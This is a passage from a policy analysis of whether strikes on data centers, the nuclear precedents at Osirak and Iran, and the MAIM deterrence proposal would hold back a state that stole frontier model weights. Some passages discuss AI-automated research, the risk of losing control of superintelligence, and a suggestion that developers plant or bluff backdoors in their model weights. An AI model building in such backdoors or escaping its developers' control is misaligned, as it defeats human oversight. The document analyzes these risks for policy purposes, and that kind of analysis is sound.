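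The reader's point applies more strongly to a defender after a strike, which needs to identify good ideas and can wait to use them until it has more chips. But it would lack some of their benefits in the meantime. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past improvements helped more as compute grew. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly separates advances that helped even the small models trained for the paper from those that helped only at larger scale. A bombed country would keep the benefits of the first kind but could lose those of the second, so the strike model may somewhat overstate how fast software recovers if it treats every improvement as equally useful at every scale.

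A country that is behind can also get better software by copying the leader. Gan's model separates a follower's own research from what it learns from the frontier, for example through published papers. With the numbers Gan chose, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of this follower's research compute, its own research would fall to about a third of its former speed, but its total progress would fall by only about 13 percent. Gan derives the 81 percent from an assumed scenario rather than measuring it. The equation also assumes the follower can absorb the leader's ideas without using any compute, which is too generous because it would have to train a model to benefit from most of them. Even so, the strike model probably overstates the delay for a country that can still learn from its rivals.

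### Theft in month 0, a strike in month 2

A thief who already has the victim's best model does not need to train one to reach that level. The delay in the strike model therefore applies only if the thief intends to train the next model.

Suppose the victim finishes a new generation of its model every six months and the thief's own developers are six months behind, the lag that Gan assumes. In month 0 the thief steals the generation the victim has just finished. In month 2 the victim strikes and delays the thief's training program by 24 months, which is in the lower half of the researcher's range of one to five years. The table shows the month when each side has each generation.

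| Generation | Victim | Thief, no theft and no strike | Thief, strike without theft | Thief, theft then strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | 0 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| Next | 6 | 12 | 36 | 36 at the latest |
| One after | 12 | 18 | 42 | 42 at the latest |

Without a theft, the strike keeps the target country from having the first generation until month 30. If the country steals the model, it has that generation from the start and can keep using it after the strike, though on fewer machines. The strike still delays the next generation by two years if the stolen model doesn't help the country build it. Striking earlier in the 24-month program would not deny the country the first generation either, unless the attacker struck before the theft and destroyed nearly every machine that could run the model.

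The strike also makes the theft more valuable. Stealing the first generation would have saved the thief six months without a strike, but it saves 30 months after one. A thief whose training has stopped would gain just as much by stealing the victim's next model, so a victim that strikes after one theft has to expect a second attempt. Wildeford similarly argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that stolen models could keep China competitive with the United States even if its own industry fell behind.

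Publicly available models also shorten the delay to the next generation. If the best open-weight models stay less than a year behind the closed ones, the thief could download a model as good as the victim's next generation by about month 18. The thief would then reach that level six months later than it would have without the strike, instead of 24. The strike delays the thief by the full two years only for models better than any it can download or steal.

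The thief loses more if the attacker keeps bombing new data centers or if the 24 months turn out to be 60. In the second case, the next generation arrives in month 72 instead of month 36, but the thief has the stolen model throughout.

### A stolen researcher with few chips

A stolen model may help the thief build the next one sooner. In Gan's model, the speed of AI progress equals the productivity of research multiplied by the square root of research compute. Better models make research more productive because they write code, propose experiments and analyze results. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between a model that can automate the engineering work and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. On that assumption, a thief that lost 99 percent of its research compute but stole the second kind of model to replace the first would progress as fast as before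 the strike. To offset a 90 percent loss, it would need to steal a model about halfway between the two.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of open research questions, raises the same worry. If a country has AI that can automate AI research, it might be able to break out of an agreement very quickly even with limited compute, so rivals might have to demand that it delete the system. The paper adds that deletion would be hard to verify.

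Evidence from 2026 shows AI systems getting better at one relevant task, improving someone else's finished weights. Clark (2026) reported results in *Import AI 468* on PostTrainBench, which tests how much an AI system can improve an open-weight model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent in September 2025. By March 2026 the best score was 23.2 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8 percent, and Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent alone and 44.7 percent inside Locus, a system the company Intology built to organize its work. Intology said the benchmark's creators had checked the result for cheating. With more compute, Locus also produced versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that collectively beat the developer's own tuned release across the test's tasks.

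A thief could do this kind of post-training with the chips that survive a strike. But Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion weights, about a six-hundredth as many as Mistral Large 4, and a frontier developer has already done extensive post-training on its model, so the easy gains would mostly be gone before the thief got the files. Locus also added ten points to Opus 5's score, and a thief who stole only the weights would have to write a similar system. The results make it likely that a thief could adapt a stolen model to particular tasks, such as attacking a certain kind of network, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could train the next generation.

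With few chips left for experiments, the stolen model would help most with research that needs few trials, such as finding errors in training code or reducing the compute needed for inference. More efficient inference would also free chips for experiments.

The victim has the same model as the thief and more chips. Suppose the victim had ten times as much compute as the thief before the strike, the ratio that Astral Codex Ten gives for the United States and China. After a strike that destroys 90 percent of the thief's compute, the victim has a hundred times as much. By Gan's formula, the thief's research would then run at a tenth of the victim's speed, so work that takes the victim six months would take the thief five years. The thief would speed up as it replaced its chips and learned from what others published, but it would have trouble overtaking the victim unless the victim stopped its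 own research.

The stolen model would therefore fall further behind the victim's newest model each year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times as much effective compute improves a model by about one human standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between an average test taker and one who beats 84 percent of the others. The estimate is based on exam and contest results and has wide error bars. If the victim's compute and its largest training runs grow fourfold a year while its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Its newest model would then pull ahead of the stolen one by about one standard deviation a year. The lead would reach about three standard deviations, and the victim would have finished six further generations, before the thief trained its own successor in month 36.

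Aging matters most to a thief racing for the most capable AI, and such a thief might gain little from the theft if it had strong developers of its own. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. If the gap were three months, a Chinese thief would gain three months by stealing a released model. It would gain more only if the stolen model had not been released or if the victim bombed China's data centers afterward.

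The stolen model would become less useful for hacking only as fast as defenders fixed the flaws it could find. Defenders with newer models would presumably fix many of them within three years, so the stolen model would lose some of its usefulness even without a strike. Old industrial control systems would remain exposed for longer because their owners rarely update them.

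## Attacks on nuclear programs: Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 and 2026

States have attacked one another's nuclear plants since 1942, usually to keep an enemy from building a bomb, so there is a record of how much these attacks destroy and how quickly the targets recover. Scholars have argued most about Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 were far larger, and inspectors have still not seen the damage.

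A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or roughly 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a bomb maker has to separate it chemically from the used fuel. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of linked centrifuges, and weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Both routes need large, unusual plants, and attackers have mostly targeted them.

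### Did the Osirak raid work?

In the 1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor, usually called Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes.

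People who call the raid a success point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the US National Security Council, argued more cautiously that the raid only set Saddam back, but by enough to leave him without a bomb in 1991, and that sanctions and inspections then kept him from ever getting one. Amos Yadlin, one of the Israeli pilots, wrote that neither Iraq nor Syria, whose reactor Israel bombed in 2007, had fully resumed its program. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes and disputes his claim.

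In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the American political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the Osiraq reactor was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could make one kilogram a year, Iraqi scientists two, the French four and the Israelis eight. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about five kilograms, so making enough plutonium for the first bomb would have taken between eight months and five years without interference.

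Somebody would probably have noticed if Iraq had used the Osirak reactor to make plutonium for a weapon. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were to visit as often as every two weeks. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, and more fuel than normal research. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped. Critics argued that Iraq could have shut the inspectors out on some pretext, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answered that some French technicians had stayed on site during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

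After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins, while Jafar's teams worked on uranium enrichment at sites the inspectors did not know about. The KGB taught them how to disguise and disperse their plants. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and the equipment to make more, and the former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that it would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Some of this history comes from contradictory memoirs by Iraqi scientists, and several people accused one of them, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating his role.

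*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), a study based on newer Iraqi sources, found that the raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability a decade later. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq intended Osirak to teach its scientists what they would need to know if they later acquired a larger reactor outside international inspection, not to make plutonium for bombs.

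Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considered the best, also argued that it had pushed Iraq onto the harder route. The main disagreement is about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked. If Saddam had already decided to build a bomb, the raid delayed him by years, but if the raid persuaded him to commit, Israel destroyed a reactor of little military use and created a determined opponent. Reiter mentions an order from Saddam in December 1979 to build a weapon, but his source is Hamza. Braut-Hegghammer's account is more convincing on this point because it rests on a wider set of Iraqi sources.

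According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the US State Department's intelligence branch wrote in a classified assessment that the bombing had set Iraq's program back only temporarily and might have done more harm than good. Scott Silverstone, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, uses the raid to illustrate a "preventive war paradox", in which a successful operation leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* applies his idea to Iran.

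Iraq's nuclear program ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Bombing during that war destroyed only part of the program. A survey commissioned by the US Air Force found that the coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the war began, and that UN inspectors later discovered more than twenty. The inspectors eliminated the rest of the program after Iraq's defeat.

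The 1981 raid also left intact about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel that France had delivered to Iraq in 1980. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash project to turn its reactor fuel into a single bomb, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

### Resolution 487

Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from further such attacks or threats. It also asked Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Council recognized Iraq's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology and considered Iraq entitled to redress for the damage. The resolution contained no sanctions, which allowed the United States to vote for it.

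The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. A state that accepts inspections is supposed to gain some security in return, but Israel bombed Iraq's reactor even though Iraq had accepted them. Iran now uses the same argument to keep inspectors out.

### Sixteen attacks compared

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. It separates peacetime raids from those made during a war between the attacker and the target, such as Allied attacks on Germany's program, strikes in the Iran–Iraq War and the coalition's bombing of Iraq in 1991.

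The peacetime raids delayed the target's nuclear program, but only modestly. The wartime raids achieved less because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The raids that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb. Such early raids are also the hardest to justify under international law, because the threat is still distant.

The peacetime result rests on very few cases. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Osirak and on the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar. Historians still disagree about the Osirak raid. Both target countries had concentrated their programs in one place and depended on foreign suppliers. France, for example, refused to help Iraq's program after the raid.

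Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief proposes a hypothesis that fits these cases. A state that has barely begun a nuclear program may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, while a state with advanced technology can rebuild faster and has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. Results for states in between are likely to be mixed. She considers the hypothesis plausible, but there are too few cases to test it.

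In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps expected bombing to work badly against Iran because the country had spread its program over several sites, might have undiscovered ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild quickly.

### How long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

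Officials soon gave different estimates of the delay to Iran's program. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. The Pentagon later estimated about two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said the delay was many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told CBS News that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and then admitted it was serious.

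These estimates differed partly because they covered different tasks. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges could take years, but starting a few groups of centrifuges in a hidden workshop might take months. A government that wants one bomb needs only the hidden workshop if it still has highly enriched uranium. American and Israeli officials also had reason to overstate the delay because they wanted credit for a success, while Iranian officials had reason to understate it because they did not want to look beaten.

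Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough by the agency's standard for about ten bombs if enriched further. Raising natural uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent, so the stockpile preserves much of the work done by the destroyed plants.

Nobody outside Iran can say for certain where the stockpile is. Grossi said in March 2026 that his agency suspected a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan (Murphy and Götz, 2026, *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*). In July he told Russian state media that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (Sputnik, 2026, *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). Satellites have since photographed vehicles moving near the tunnels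 (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*), but the pictures cannot show whether the vehicles carried uranium.

Know-how is even harder to destroy. Israel killed at least 14 scientists in June 2025, according to its ambassador to France, but Iran had been building centrifuges for two decades and many other people knew how to build them. Grossi told CBS that Iran's knowledge could not be undone. The agency had also been unable to monitor Iran's production of centrifuge parts since 2021, so it could not say how many machines were in storage when the bombing started.

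### The strikes of 2026 and the inspectors

By November 2025 inspectors were working again at many of the sites the bombing had missed (IAEA, 2025), but Iran had not let them return to the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, including its nuclear facilities. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, lists Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan as targets in both campaigns. Two days into the war the IAEA (2026) had found no radiation above the usual background level. That was weak evidence about the uranium, since a leak inside a tunnel might not have reached the monitors.

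The second attack came eight months after the first, although the Pentagon had estimated that the first delayed the nuclear program by two years. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because the 2026 war was about more than the nuclear program. Neither campaign gave the attackers control of the uranium, and the agency hasn't been able to find out what the second one achieved because Iran has refused to admit inspectors.

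In June 2026 the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding that Iran declare its uranium stocks (i24NEWS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran declare uranium stockpiles*, 2026). In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but did not get into any of the other key sites.

In its report of 13 November, the agency wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. It has not found that Iran moved the uranium to a weapons program, but it cannot rule that out. It has lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that shows where material is. The agency also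 does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, blamed the loss of knowledge on "massive unlawful military attacks" on facilities under safeguards. He also complained that the agency's members had passed nearly ten resolutions in response to Israel's 1981 raid but none in response to the much larger attacks on Iran (Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes both remarks). The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out and that Iran should let them in. Iran also fears that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets, and the American military's offer in November of up to $20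 million for information on its nuclear program is unlikely to have eased that fear.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the country had built underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The strikes reduced both Iran's known capacity and what outsiders know about its remaining capacity. Before June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency could give the size of Iran's most dangerous stockpile to within a few kilograms. It now relies on satellite pictures and what Iran tells it.

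### Delay as an aim in itself

An attacker may think a strike worthwhile even if it knows the target will recover. Israel's policy of keeping hostile states from getting nuclear weapons is named after Menachem Begin, who was prime minister in 1981. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, weighs the risks of such strikes against the chance that time will bring a gentler solution. A hostile regime might fall, or other powers might persuade it to give up its program, as they persuaded Libya. The institute counts this possibility as a reason to hold off, but the same possibility can make delaying a program valuable, because each year gained is another in which one of these things might happen.

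In a policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer asks, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" The decade after the Osirak strike ended well for Israel because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which nobody had planned on in 1981. She doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting solution and thinks talks with the target country matter more.

To hold a program back for ten years, an attacker would need about five campaigns if each set it back two years, but about 30 if each set it back four months. The attacker would also have to find the rebuilt plants every time. Israel could not have repeated Osirak against Iraq's enrichment sites because it did not know where they were. The United States and Israel struck Iran twice, but a second strike on the same tunnels could not have destroyed any uranium that Iran had moved in between.

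A delay could be worth more in AI than in nuclear weapons, because a stolen model would fall behind newer models during a delay like those modeled for strikes on compute, whereas Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium will be as useful for a bomb in 2036 as they are now. Large new data centers are also harder to hide than a workshop for a few hundred centrifuges, so an attacker could see when to strike again.

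### Uranium and weights compared

| | Iran's nuclear program | A stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 440 kg at 60 percent, which can't grow unless centrifuges run | As many copies as the thief has drives |
| Effect of use | Each bomb uses up part of the stock | The files stay the same |
| Work remaining | More enrichment, conversion to metal, building a weapon | Loading the files onto servers |
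| Plants needed | Enrichment and conversion plants built for the purpose | Ordinary AI servers |
| Know-how | Iran's own, and it survives | The developer's, largely built into the weights, plus the thief's own |

The case for strikes depends most on the work that remained. Even if all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent survived, Iran could not put it into a standard bomb without further steps that need special equipment. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued in June 2025 that Iran could not make a weapon without the conversion plant that the strikes had destroyed at Isfahan. He may have been too confident, because a small secret plant might do the same job, but the Isfahan plant was a reasonable target. A thief with readable weights has no comparable step left, and companies use the servers the thief needs for many other things.

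Because Iran's uranium stock is limited, even a partly successful strike is also useful. If a strike buried half of the uranium for good, Iran could make about five bombs instead of ten and would have to consider more carefully whether to test one. Destroying half of the copies of a model has no such effect. Destroying chips is the closest counterpart to destroying uranium, but the thief can buy more chips, and running the model does not use up the surviving ones.

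The target's experts survive an attack on either nuclear facilities or compute, but a nuclear program needs its experts far more. Iraq's program hardened after the 1981 raid and had thousands of scientists, yet after ten years it still had not built a bomb, partly because it had not solved the weapon's design. A thief of model weights needs only engineers who can run a large model. Killing or scattering the thief's best researchers would slow work on its next model but would not affect the stolen one.

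Inspectors can also verify that a nuclear program has ended by accounting for its uranium. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons around 1990, and the IAEA then compared the country's remaining uranium with its production records. Iran could in principle settle most doubts about its stockpile the same way by opening the tunnels to inspectors. A thief who wanted the bombing to stop could not offer similar evidence that every copy of the model weights had been deleted.

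Israel and the United States lost the inspectors' view of Iran's nuclear program when they bombed it. An attacker that bombed AI data centers would have no such access to lose, because no agency inspects them. The thief could still respond as Iraq did, by spending more and hiding its program better.

A state with a complete copy of a frontier model resembles one that already has nuclear weapons more than it resembles Iraq in 1981. According to the policy brief, attackers have chosen states suspected of working toward a nuclear option over those on the threshold of a weapon. The United States considered attacking China's program during the Cold War but decided against it, and never tried to destroy the arsenal by bombing after China tested a weapon in 1964. Fear of retaliation explains much of that restraint, and a thief with a stolen model may be less feared. But the peacetime raids that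 delayed a program hit states that still had to make their bomb material. The AI equivalent would be a strike on a data center where a rival was still training its own model, before it had stolen a finished one.

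## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the finished model

The nuclear record favors attacking a program before it has produced anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed deterrence based on the threat of such attacks, arguing that the fear of sabotage could keep any state from racing to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The three Americans named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

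Hendrycks and colleagues start from what governments would fear if a rival came close to superintelligence. If the rival kept control of the system, it might gain a "strategic monopoly", a lead so large that even nuclear weapons would not protect other states. If it lost control, the system might harm everyone. Other states would have reason to disable the project in either case, and a government that expected this would see little point in starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence needs no treaty, only a shared recognition that rivals could disable any large project.

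They doubt that anyone could protect such a project. Above-ground data centers currently have no defense against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. The paper also proposes that rivals agree not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in 1972 so that each stayed open to retaliation.

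The three deny that they are calling for attacks on anyone's data centers and compare their work to Cold War analysis of MAD. Their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is more prescriptive. In it they wrote that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing project will provoke retaliation, and they called for stronger cyberattack capabilities and closer surveillance of rival programs.

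### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the hostile measures as a ladder. It starts with espionage to learn what a rival is building, followed by covert sabotage, such as insiders or hackers spoiling a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, then kinetic attacks on the same targets. At the top are broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centers at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They want governments to discuss the ladder openly so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war.

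*Superintelligence Strategy* prefers the lower levels of escalation. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck, which would let the attacker avoid a diplomatic crisis. The paper says some leaders might consider bombing if milder measures failed, "though kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary".

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists the theft of model weights under covert sabotage in its diagram of the escalation ladder, next to attacks that degrade training. This is an odd place for theft, because the victim's model still works after being copied. A defender of the proposal later gave a reason for putting it there.

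### Training runs and fleets of AI researchers

The threat is meant to stop an AI project before it is finished. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state that seeks a monopoly must assume that competitors will disable its project "before it nears completion". In TIME, they described a rival on the cusp of superintelligence, not one that already had it.

The most feared project in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this only made progress ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

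A fleet of AI researchers is made up of copies of a finished model, so running it is inference. It still counts as a project because the copies are building something better, so the threat applies to some inference as well as to training. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centers that only run consumer services, and they hope inspections could help states tell the difference.

Using a stolen model to advise officials or translate documents would fall on the permitted side of that line, but setting 10,000 copies to work on AI research would not. Hacking is harder to place. Hendrycks and colleagues list highly sophisticated cyberattack skills, along with expert virology and fully autonomous AI research, as the capabilities that should guide policy, but they do not say how much hacking with a finished model would justify sabotage.

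### Weights a rival superpower will probably get

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect American companies to prevent the most capable states from stealing their weights. They argue that doing so would take years of extreme effort, drive away foreign researchers, and require moving the remaining staff to an isolated site. By their account, Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They add that such measures would make escalation more likely, presumably because a project that rivals cannot see into looks like a bid for dominance.

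*Superintelligence Strategy* would accept security that stops well-financed terrorists and insiders who want to publish the weights out of conviction. It treats publication as a greater danger than theft by a superpower, because anyone could then use the model to help make biological weapons. In a comparison of policies, it recommends that several "responsible states" hold AI weights that could serve as weapons. Theft by one superpower from another might not break this arrangement, depending on which states count as responsible.

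One of their suggestions would affect the copies after a theft. A company could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that it had put backdoors in its weights, meaning hidden flaws that it could later exploit. A thief who believed this would hesitate to trust any copy, even one stored where no missile could reach it. But the thief could still run the model on a closed network, where the company would have trouble exploiting the flaws, and check the model's work before relying on it.

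### What a theft takes out of the threat

Once the thief has a finished model, most of the ladder loses some of its force:

| Measure | Against a project under way | Against a thief with a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Shows how close the project is | May reveal the theft, but probably not every copy |
| Covert sabotage | Can spoil or slow the training run | Can slow work on a successor; the stolen weights need no more training |
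| Open cyberattack | Can interrupt the run | Interrupts service until the thief restores it from backups |
| Kinetic attack | Destroys chips the run needs | Reduces the number of copies at work and delays a successor |
| Broader hostilities | Put pressure on the government | Put the same pressure on the government |

Only broader hostilities are as effective after a theft as before, and they work by punishing the rival. The other measures still threaten large-scale use and further development of the model, but not uses that need only a few servers.

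An example with invented numbers shows why a threat that deters a race may not deter a theft. Suppose a model is worth 100 units to a government: 20 for uses that need a few servers, 30 for uses that need large amounts of compute, and 50 as a starting point for the next model. Training the model costs 30 and stealing it costs 5. Rivals have an 80 percent chance of disabling any large project.

A government that trains the model itself has a one in five chance of getting it, for an expected value of 20. That is less than the cost, so it does not try. A government that steals the model keeps the 20 units from small-scale use whatever happens and has a one in five chance of getting the other 80, which adds an expected 16. Its total expected value is 36, at a cost of 5.

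Even if sabotage were certain to succeed, the thief would still come out 15 units ahead. To deter the theft, the victim would have to threaten to punish the thief with further damage worth more than that. If the small-scale uses were worth less than the 5 units it cost to steal the model, a reliable threat of sabotage would be enough. The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest against governments that want the model mainly for intelligence work, and strongest against those that want to build its successor.

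The victim also has less time to respond. A training run takes months, during which a rival can notice it, issue a warning and try mild measures before harsh ones. Copying a finished model can take less than an hour. By the time the victim discovers the theft, there may be no project to stop, and the victim can only demand that the thief limit its use of the model.

### The critics

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compared MAIM with seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and found that it clearly lacked four of them and might lack the rest. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, for instance, whereas AI improves gradually. A government could move toward superintelligence in steps each too small to justify an attack. Its rivals might not see the steps, or might not understand how dangerous the system had become.

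They also doubted that sabotage would succeed, since developers can rebuild, and doubted that governments would believe the threats. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so the Chinese government would have to consider whether sabotaging an American project risked nuclear war.

Their article gives theft as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. This weakens the proposal in a different way from the problem of surviving copies. If finished models leak, no state can expect a lasting monopoly, so states have less reason to attack their rivals' projects.

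In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI for now, listed seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them are a red line that outsiders can monitor, a believable ability to carry out the threat, and a threat that outweighs the expected gain. He concluded that MAIM fell short on all three.

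He thought sabotage would mostly cause delay. A developer whose training run went wrong could return to the last good version of the model and continue. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he had observed, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept advancing at a slower pace. He had not seen an exercise in which sabotage or missiles stopped AI development altogether. He stressed that this was a limited sample, and the exercises show only what players believed would happen.

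If a government believes that superintelligence would bring permanent security or world dominance, even the one-to-five-year delay estimated in the strike model may not deter it. The deterring state would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. MIRI warns that this moves MAIM from denial toward punishment, which carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

MIRI made this argument about states that build their own models, but it applies more strongly to a thief. The thief can always go back to the stolen model, so later sabotage can't set the thief back further than the day of the theft. If the victim's model could already do AI research on its own, the thief would also skip the months of development in which rivals might have noticed its progress. MIRI calls deployment of such systems the latest possible moment to react, and a thief could reach that point overnight.

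MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in data centers to train a frontier model. This would delay some benefits of advanced AI. But such a limit would work better after a theft, because it would apply to the thief's chips wherever its model came from. A thief that stayed within the limit could still run a few copies of the model, but would have trouble building a successor.

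### A clearer red line and a smaller gap

Hendrycks responded to the criticism about red lines on X. According to MIRI, he wrote that a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be a red line, and that it would probably take months and be visible enough to disrupt. A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the same point in nearly the same words, and adds that governments could refine their red lines through official and unofficial talks. MIRI replied that the process might go too fast for anyone to respond, and that AI's share of research would grow smoothly, with no obvious moment when people handed the work over.

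Once a model has been stolen, it is harder to tell when the line has been crossed. Outsiders can see a large data center, but not whether the copies inside are answering customers or designing a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections that could show the difference. MIRI found this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when its threat applied.

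Another commenter under the article defended the idea of theft as sabotage. The commenter argued that the danger comes from the gap between states' capabilities, not from the level any one state has reached, so two states that stay close have little reason to attack each other. Stealing weights narrows the gap, which makes it "arguably a type of maiming attack". The commenter agreed with Wildeford and Delaney that poor visibility and uncertain results would make MAIM less stable than MAD, but thought they had overstated the difficulties.

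The argument explains the diagram, since sabotage closes the gap by slowing the leader and theft closes it by helping the follower catch up. Theft also gives every state another reason not to race, because a leader that expects rivals to copy the result can expect a smaller return on its spending.

Sabotage and theft affect safety differently. Hendrycks and colleagues want a stalemate that delays superintelligence and so reduces the risk that somebody loses control of it. Sabotaging a training run serves that purpose. Stealing the finished model gives two governments access to the most advanced system. Both can then use it for AI research, and each may worry that the other will go first.

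Theft may also narrow the gap only briefly, since the thief gets the model but not the research methods behind it. The commenter noted that when progress speeds up, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. If a recursion made progress ten times faster, a copy stolen three months earlier would be as far behind as a 30-month-old copy would have been at the earlier pace. To keep up, the thief would have to keep stealing or start a recursion of its own.

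### Should the victim strike, and could the thief still threaten?

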